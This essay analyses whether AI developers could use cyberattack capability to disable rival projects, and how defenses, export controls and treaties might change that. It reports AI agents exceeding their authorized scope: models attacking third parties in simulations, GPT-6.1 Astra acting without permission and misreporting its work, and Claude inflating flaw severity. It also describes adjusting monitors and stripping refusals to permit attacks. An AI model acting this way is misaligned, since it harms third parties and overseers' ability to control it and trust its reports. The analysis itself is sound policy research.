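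A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark of attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

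Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, is more reserved. It finds that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two assessments are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of security levels. A later result from AISI, which has no product to sell, supports OpenAI's designation, at least for a simulated target. But the designation does not mean that Astra can break into every system.

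Irregular also found that Astra's average success at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success at evading detection was barely higher, at 52% compared with 51%. A thief who is caught about half the time may still make a profit, but a leader trying to disable several rivals would probably lose the advantage of surprise as soon as one attack was detected.

### Biological capability

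A careful developer would not release a pathogen to stop its rivals, so biological capability does little to make a pivotal act feasible. It does make the act more urgent, because other people could use that capability to cause a catastrophe.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They received no training in the laboratory work. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off.

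Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). But with only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by three-quarters.

The partial results were more favorable to AI. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. An analysis they designed after seeing the data estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range again included no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

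Novices gained far more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Language models evidently help novices answer questions about laboratory work more than they help them learn the manual skills to do it. The laboratory trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer than those it tested, and its participants were beginners rather than trained biologists. For now, public evidence that AI has made attack easier is much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology.

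### Reach and lasting effect

To end the acute risk period, an attack would have to reach every project that could soon build a dangerous AI. Criminals can choose the weakest networks, so a model that could break into 30% of company networks would be extremely valuable to them but nearly useless for a pivotal act. Haigh's judgment that the newest models could compromise some British companies is therefore a reason to fear attackers, but not to think a pivotal act would work.

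Cost is a smaller obstacle. At $168 each, successful attacks on a thousand networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. But the important targets would be larger and more varied, and some would belong to governments with security teams watching for intruders. Attackers would need another method to reach computers with no outside connection.

Breaking in also does not stop a project for long. AISI's simulations end when the model gains control, but a decisive act would only be starting then. The owners can disconnect their machines, restore backups and start again. After an AI-powered attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, some of its online services were down for days, according to Engadget. If each attack halted a project for a week, the leader would need 52 successful attacks to halt it for a year. The owner would be on guard after the first, and each attack might reveal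 the flaws it exploited.

Physical damage would last longer, because replacing chips or power equipment can take months. Cooling Tower, the AISI test closest to this, was solved in 3 of 10 attempts, but disabling data centers around the world would be much harder. In November, the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). If an attack only cut the power to a data center, the project could resume when the power came back. It could also cut power to homes and hospitals, which is a reason for a careful developer to reject the method.

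### Confidence before trying

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about 5% of the time. If the leader had to disable 20 independent projects, a model with that rate would succeed against all of them less than 1% of the time. Even with a 99% chance of success against each, it would fail against at least one about 18% of the time.

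More runs could settle this for a simulation. About 300 successes in a row would be good evidence of a 99% success rate, and would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median. But they would show only that the model could beat the simulation, which the leader would have built from incomplete information about a rival's network. The rival could also change that network at any time.

A rehearsed attack can easily give misleading results, as AISI found. A configuration error gave both Astra models more initial access than AISI intended, and according to Diario TI, AISI's review had missed it. Mathur reports that the next version will test models from outside the network as well as from inside. If specialists can make their own test network easier to attack without noticing, a leader could make the same mistake when simulating someone else's network.

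AISI's forecast was wrong in the other direction, since a model solved Zero Energy sooner than predicted. Evaluators can reasonably treat their results as a floor, because they want to know the least an attacker could do. But a leader needs to know the least its model could do against the real target, and a good score on an easier target doesn't show that.

### Two companies at the same mark

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and by May, less than eight weeks later, GPT-5.5 had matched its 3 finishes in 10 attempts. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon grows only 1.3-fold in eight weeks. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, but this doesn't establish a clear lead either. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's interval of about 7% to 65%.

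GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but its launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes this in setting out the skeptics' case that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The match matters for a pivotal act even if Anthropic was right. A company that tried to disable an equal rival would face defenders who could use a model as good as its own to search for the same flaws, detect the intrusion and perhaps strike back. It would also have to worry about whoever reached that level next, since two companies had already done so separately.

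However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Diario TI dates to July, never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run. OpenAI therefore went from consistent failure to consistent success in about two months. If its rivals were two months behind, OpenAI could have had an ability that none of them had, even with a modest lead on general benchmarks. AISI has yet to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, so we can't tell from the public results whether this happened.

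OpenAI still released the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days after the Critical designation, calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited the advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and public users get a version trained to refuse harmful requests. But OpenAI can hardly surprise its rivals with an ability it has announced, and the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

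Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, considers China the country best positioned to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. If the United States or Britain tried to disable Chinese AI projects, it would therefore face a capable opponent that could retaliate.

Nor does a fast attack make up for a short lead, since testing and preparation take up most of the seven-month act described earlier.

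### Can a leader trust its tool?

A decisive act would also require the leader to give a highly capable model great freedom to attack other people's systems. Developers' agents acted outside their authorized scope several times in 2026, and the NCSC called such incidents a serious reminder of the risks of AI.

OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when tempted to do so instead of their assigned task. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attempted this 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on third parties, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be true because a model may behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another, and a pivotal act would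 be a situation that no developer had tested.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. It sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

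GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, but it was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A pivotal act would need an agent exceptionally good at both. One that gave up easily would leave rival projects running, and one that ignored limits might damage systems the leader meant to spare, including those of a nuclear-armed state. If one operation in a hundred went beyond its instructions, an act of a thousand operations would include about ten that did.

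Staff could not closely supervise so many operations at once. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, and a thousand such runs would produce over 15,000 hours of activity. OpenAI uses automated monitors that can stop Astra when its actions appear unauthorized. A leader would have to adjust such monitors to allow attacks on its chosen targets while still catching attacks on anyone else. It would also have to remove the refusals that normally keep a model from carrying out attacks.

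The leader would also depend on its own model's account of the attack. It could check for itself whether a rival's public services had stopped, but finding out whether a copy of the rival's model survived on a disconnected machine would be much harder. If the leader's model wrongly reported that no copy remained, the leader could stop the attack too soon.

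## Can defenses be adopted before attack capability spreads?

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws, but they have to finish before attackers get similar AI. The defenders' head start is the time between the first AI system with a dangerous capability and its wide availability to attackers. The adoption lag is the time between a defense becoming available and its use by most of those who need it. Most people have protection in time if

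time to create the defense + adoption lag ≤ head start.

A world that could manage this again and again would have much less need for one actor to disarm everybody else.

### Why the head start ends

A capability that only the richest companies can afford becomes cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of better chips and algorithms: more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and those who already spend heavily get better models for their money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others follow as the price falls. If training a model with a dangerous ability cost $100 million and the price fell by two-thirds every year, it would cost about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four.

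The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that nobody can keep a fixed capability away from terrorists indefinitely. If a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, she writes, inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She says that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

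Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". It starts once people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, which may be before any AI can do it. If evaluators foresaw a capability six months before the first model had it, and attackers got it seven months after, defenders would have thirteen months. Better forecasts and later releases of open-weight models therefore lengthen the buffer.

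The defenses need not involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that society should adapt to AI as well as trying to modify what AI can do. It distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. In a cyberattack on a hospital, the threat of prison might deter the attacker, repaired software might stop the attack, and good backups might get the hospital working again. Backups are useful even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

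### Four to seven months

The best measurements of the head start come from cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two leading Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

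The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had never been among the best at cyberattacks. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations. Together, these results give the four-to-seven-month lag mentioned earlier, which is shorter than in 2025.

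Attackers who have a model's weights face few other barriers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A lag of four to seven months from April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have ended between early August and early November. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match such a large jump. In July, Kimi K3 became the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, though still far behind the leading closed ones, and it helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The head start at this level may therefore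 last longer than seven months, but only against attackers who depend on published weights, because a state with its own AI developers or a thief with a stolen model would not have to wait for them.

### How fast organizations repair known flaws

Organizations were getting slower at repairing software flaws before Mythos Preview existed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers have already used, which are the most urgent to fix. The more than 13,000 organizations covered by Verizon's yearly breach report fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

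The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analyzes them by instance, meaning roughly one copy of a flaw on one system. The table's numbers of quick repairs are derived from his other figures.

| Flaws in CISA's catalog | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
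| Repaired within 28 days | about 216 million | about 343 million |
| Repaired before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |

Defenders made about 59% more repairs within four weeks, but they had 78% more to make. The median instance still took nine days to repair after detection. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably higher because it counts a repair as complete only once an organization has fixed every copy. Abbasi does not expect anyone to repair another 9% of instances, about 47 million, soon. He proposes automated repair, a service that Qualys has an interest in selling, but the records do support his view that the number of repairs needed grew faster than the number made.

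Attackers have meanwhile become quicker. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the average time from the release of a patch (a software update that repairs a flaw) to the first attack using that flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this time was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch was out. Installing patches quickly still protects people from later attackers. At least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

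AI does not seem to have caused most of this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (CPO Magazine, 2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame a shortage of patching capacity more than AI-assisted attacks.

In 2026, AI greatly increased the workload. By mid-November, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. The US standards agency NIST, which had analyzed more than 42,000 newly reported flaws in 2025, said it could no longer keep up and would analyze the most important flaws first (Help Net Security, *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*, 2026).

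Attackers never use most flaws, however. Of roughly 95,000 flaws registered by mid-November 2026, about 200 were in CISA's catalog. A defender who could identify those 200 in advance would have few flaws to repair. Abbasi finds that trying to predict which flaws attackers will use works well for a minority of organizations. But attackers use so few flaws partly because turning one into an attack takes work, and AI is reducing that work. Defenders who ignored the other 94,800 could be vulnerable if attackers began using several thousand of them.

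### How many systems a head start protects

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders repair half of the remaining systems in every period of a fixed length, the halving time. Then

share of systems repaired = 1 − (1/2)^(time available ÷ halving time).

If the share of unsafe systems halves every two months, 75% of systems are safe after four months and 91% after seven. If it halves every six months, 37% are safe after four months and 55% after seven.

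This assumes that the fix exists on the first day. People who find a flaw customarily give the developer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. If writing the fix takes all 90 days, a four-month head start leaves about one month to install it, and a seven-month head start leaves about four.

| Halving time | 4-month head start, repair ready | 7-month head start, repair ready | 4-month head start, repair takes 3 months | 7-month head start, repair takes 3 months |
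|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 91% | 29% | 75% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% | 11% | 37% |

Writing the repair a month faster helps exactly as much as having an extra month of head start. Neither helps with systems that nobody will ever repair. If these made up 9% of the total, as in Qualys's long tail, no head start could protect more than 91% of systems.

Criminals can attack whichever systems haven't been repaired, but someone who wants to shut down a country's electricity has to attack particular systems, and defenders can repair those first.

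### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this idea when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft were among the first. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best tools, far more than the roughly 200 partners in the project so far.

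The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 flaws that the partners or the model rated high or critical. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

Firefox is the clearest success. Its developer, Mozilla, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many Firefox security bugs as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla could do this because it controls Firefox's code, employs people to repair it, and can update users' browsers automatically.

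Progress was much slower on open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count on November 2.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
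| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 97 flaws a month while the number of reports grew by more than 600 a month. At that rate, the 4,458 reports still open in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. The table lists a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, but Anthropic points out that users may not have installed it. The adoption lag starts only at that release, so for most of the reported flaws it had not begun.

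### Where repair stalled

People could not check and repair flaws as fast as AI found them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic called human review the limiting step. Maintainers were also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Meanwhile, companies using Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

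The flood of reports began before the project's larger batches. According to *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, bug-report programs at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and at the company HackerOne closed because they received more reports than they could handle.

Outside researchers doubt some of Anthropic's numbers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public ledger in which Anthropic records individual findings. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. By November, the ledger listed only 217 and the dashboard showed 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Part of the difference may arise because Anthropic reveals details only after a waiting period. The security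 expert Bruce Schneier also found the data odd. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they cannot check, and denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws.

Garrity also found that Claude exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor. Some unpatched reports therefore need no patch, so the true backlog is smaller than it appears in the table. But someone has to read each report to find this out, which uses up the same scarce time.

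The project also produced some evidence on whether different searchers find the same flaws, which matters for the balance between attack and defense. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says some of the November totals fell because many reports were duplicates of Anthropic's own. Those duplicates might only show that one company's models repeat themselves, but Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to Hackaday, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen several bugs that AI found and a different researcher then found independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

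When searchers tend to find the same flaws, repairs are more valuable, as in the example of the 100 flaws, but unrepaired flaws are also more dangerous because attackers are more likely to find them. If the overlap is this large, Anthropic's backlog of unrepaired flaws may be a fair guide to what the first attackers with a comparable model will find.

### How many people have to act

An incident in October shows how short the adoption lag can be. A researcher proved that he had the secret keys of an Indian company that issues certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The company had generated the keys so badly that one of them was the number 4. Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three, according to Hackaday. Other software relying on the same certificates was expected to remain exposed far longer, because no single company could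 update it.

Two browser makers could protect most people on the web in an afternoon, but a fix for an open-source library has to pass through its maintainers, then the companies that build products with it, and then everyone who owns those products. AI can speed up the work at each stage, but a hospital still has to wait until an operation is over to restart the equipment it is using. Even governments have trouble speeding up this process. When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH in November, CISA gave US federal agencies three days to install the fix, but it has no such power over most other users.

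Defenders also have to do all this repeatedly. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks the best AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows 1.8-fold in four months and 2.8-fold in seven. By the time open-weight models match one closed model, a stronger closed model is out and may find flaws the first one missed. In November, maintainers were still working through reports from Mythos Preview, two months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

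This is the risky period when flaws are easy to find but not yet easy to fix. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance warned in April that "attackers gain disproportionate benefit" during this period because existing patching processes were not built to handle so many flaws (IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026)). Anthropic agrees that the period is risky but expects code to become much safer afterwards, since developers will be able to catch flaws before release. Firefox is some evidence for this, though Mozilla had advantages that most maintainers lack.

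### Biological defenses

Nobody has measured a comparable head start in biology, and AISI says its cyber results should not be applied to other fields. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to providing such help. The laboratory trial described earlier found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit, so the buffer may have lasted longer than she feared.

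The lead would need to be long for defenses to be adopted in time. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. An effort of the same length, started on the first day of a seven-month lead, would finish four months after the lead ended.

Defenses that must be manufactured can also take longer to reach people than software updates. If factories working at a steady rate needed 24 months to make enough of a vaccine for everyone, they could supply 17% of people after four months and 29% after seven, compared with 75% and 91% for the faster software repair.

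Defenders can avoid part of this delay by preparing before they know which pathogen they will face. Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests examples such as antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, outbreak detection systems and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening resembles the browser case because it protects everyone once DNA suppliers agree to it. Stockpiles have to be built, but they don't require anyone to design a new drug.

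All of these plans assume that the first people to have a dangerous AI want to help the defenders. Toner therefore limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful about AI that escapes human control. If the newest model is itself the attacker, defenders get no head start and have only the defenses already in place.

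## Can governments and companies change the lead, the speed or the balance?

Governments and companies can still influence all three variables. Export controls on chips affect how far ahead a country is, agreements to hold back development affect how fast AI improves, and giving defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, affects whether defense keeps up with attack. The main proposals in 2026 conflicted, since one would lengthen the American lead and another would give it up to gain time.

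### Lengthening the American lead

In its May paper, Anthropic proposes lengthening the American lead over China from several months to 12 to 24 months. China would then match an American model released in 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic wants the US government to spend more on stopping chip smuggling, to restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants Congress to make clear that unauthorized distillation of American models is illegal.

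How hard this would be depends on how much Chinese developers would have to slow down. If American progress is steady, then

future lag = present lag + time × (1 − Chinese pace ÷ American pace).

CAISI estimated that Chinese developers were eight months behind American ones. For that lag to grow to 12 months over two years, Chinese developers would have to advance at 83% of the American pace, and for it to grow to 24 months, at a third of it. If both sides now move equally fast, cutting off smuggled chips, remote computing and distillation could produce the 12-month lag if they supply a sixth of China's progress, but they would have to supply two-thirds to produce the 24-month lag. Nobody has shown that they supply that much.

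Anthropic argues that a long lead would make AI safer, because when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States were far ahead.

Critics of racing draw the opposite conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give up the American lead, on the grounds that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. A long lead reduces the pressure only if the leader uses it to slow down, and in Anthropic's favorable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Export controls do nothing about competition between American companies that are weeks apart. A long lead would also give China more reason to race or to sabotage the leader.

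The US government adopted part of the proposal in November. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The threat fits the critics' warning, but it is weak evidence that controls speed up China's progress, because Beijing's big chip programs began years before the controls.

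A longer lead over China would also help defenders, since the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese. In the earlier example where the share of unrepaired systems halves every six months, a seven-month head start protects 55% of systems, and a 12-month one would protect 75%.

### A deal to slow everyone down

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes a way to change the speed. In its Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

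The two governments do not trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for giant data centers, which are hard to hide. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors can install monitoring equipment and inspect the other side's work. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.

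Companies continue to train and sell AI at these sites, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. These AIs work on alignment in data centers built to prevent escape. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters like nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy.

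Each side also needs a way to respond if the other leaves the agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes kill switches that let the United States and China disable each other's newer computers. They could also put new data centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would not start a war between the two powers.

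Alexander gives several reasons not to delay for longer than a decade or two. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and he points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not find every set of computers that powerful.

### How long cheating would take to pay off

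The remaining chips could supply a secret project. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project with 1.5% of the world total would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

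A rough calculation shows what that decade depends on. Suppose a secret project becomes dangerous once its chips can do what all the world's AI chips could do when the deal began. If it gets no new chips, it has to wait for better algorithms:

years needed = log(1 ÷ hidden share) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

| Hidden share of chips | Efficiency triples every year | Doubles every year | Grows 1.5-fold every year |
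|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3.8 years | 6.1 years | 10.4 years |
| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 10 years | 17 years |

On these assumptions, the largest hidden project takes more than a decade only if efficiency grows no faster than about 1.5-fold a year. Under Plan A, the consortium of governments therefore gets most of its progress from additional monitored chips and tries to slow algorithmic progress, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. But the plan also makes AI research public, so any advances that still occur would help cheaters too.

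A single large discovery could shorten the wait. One reader noted that the group's median estimate of a hidden project's computing power was equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If a human brain does the equivalent of about a quadrillion operations a second, as the reader assumed, that would be enough to run more than a million brain-like AIs. The group replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that breakthroughs which work with far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. Such a breakthrough may therefore be unlikely in any one year, but the deal has to last ten years, which makes it more likely that one will happen during the deal.

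Tom Davidson worries that the legal chips in Plan A would be "dry tinder". The plan builds a huge stock of them and forbids their use for the research that leads to superintelligence, so companies could redirect them at once if the deal collapsed. The group would like someone to work out a version that mainly restricts the number of chips. That version would leave fewer chips to redirect, but any hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total.

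The scenario puts a secret project's chance of winning below 10% and concludes it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain from signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. The slowdown is a real disadvantage for the leading country, and better inspections wouldn't remove it. According to Alexander, it is also one of China's main reasons to sign, since an enforced tie is better than losing.

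### Would governments agree, and keep agreeing?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, holds that the political prospects of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Plan A's designers share this view. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and whoever settles disputes.

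The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds no procedure in the AI 2040 scenario for settling disputes over dangerous AI. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The post argues that few governments would let a rival switch off much of their economy on such terms. It considers nuclear deterrence more stable because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas identifying dangerous AI would depend on experts who often disagree.

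One of the scenario's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thinks that even without one, open research and a mutual threat to destroy computers would improve on the present. This is a reasonable defense of the plan's direction, but each government's lawyers and generals would first ask about the missing rules.

The post also casts doubt on whether China would feel the need for a deal. China is about eight months behind in AI but leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. The scenario's author conceded that the argument for Chinese interest would be much weaker if China caught up or did not believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But in that case the United States would want a deal more, because the side falling behind has more to gain from one. Anthropic's proposal therefore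 has a mixed effect on Plan A, since a longer American lead would make China more eager to sign and the United States less eager.

American politics may be the larger obstacle. A reader of the group's announcement argued that a government frightened enough to make this deal would take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves in private hands. The group accepts that the plan needs the US government to change course and probably won't happen. It expects more political will as AI's effects grow, but secret projects become more worrying the later the deal starts. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group sees a 5–20% chance of something like Plan A happening, and about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

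### Who would hold the power?

Monitoring every large data center would let governments read most of what people do with AI. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's full guarantee that no one keeps users' data covers only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee covers up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion have no guarantee. At those limits, about a millionth of the chips would have the full guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running a strong model at home.

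The scenario's author replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives the group considered, except a long global shutdown. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have the best AI, and the public could see how companies trained it. The author added that the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private use.

Another commenter, unpersuaded, argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one without the safeguards, which the governments in charge would prefer. China and the United States could keep the chip inspections and drop the privacy rules. The author's comparison does not remove this problem, because each government needs the other to accept inspections, but neither needs the other to protect its own citizens' privacy.

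### Steps that need no treaty

Governments can also prepare for such a deal, and strengthen defenses, without agreeing to anything. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* looks for measures that have small downsides or clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research, such as developing verification technology and speeding up technologies that make society more resilient. It also aims to avoid putting more careful laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, as many voluntary restrictions do. The AI Futures Project's list of early measures includes limiting the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they release, which would give outsiders a better idea of how large the leads are.

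### What companies did in 2026

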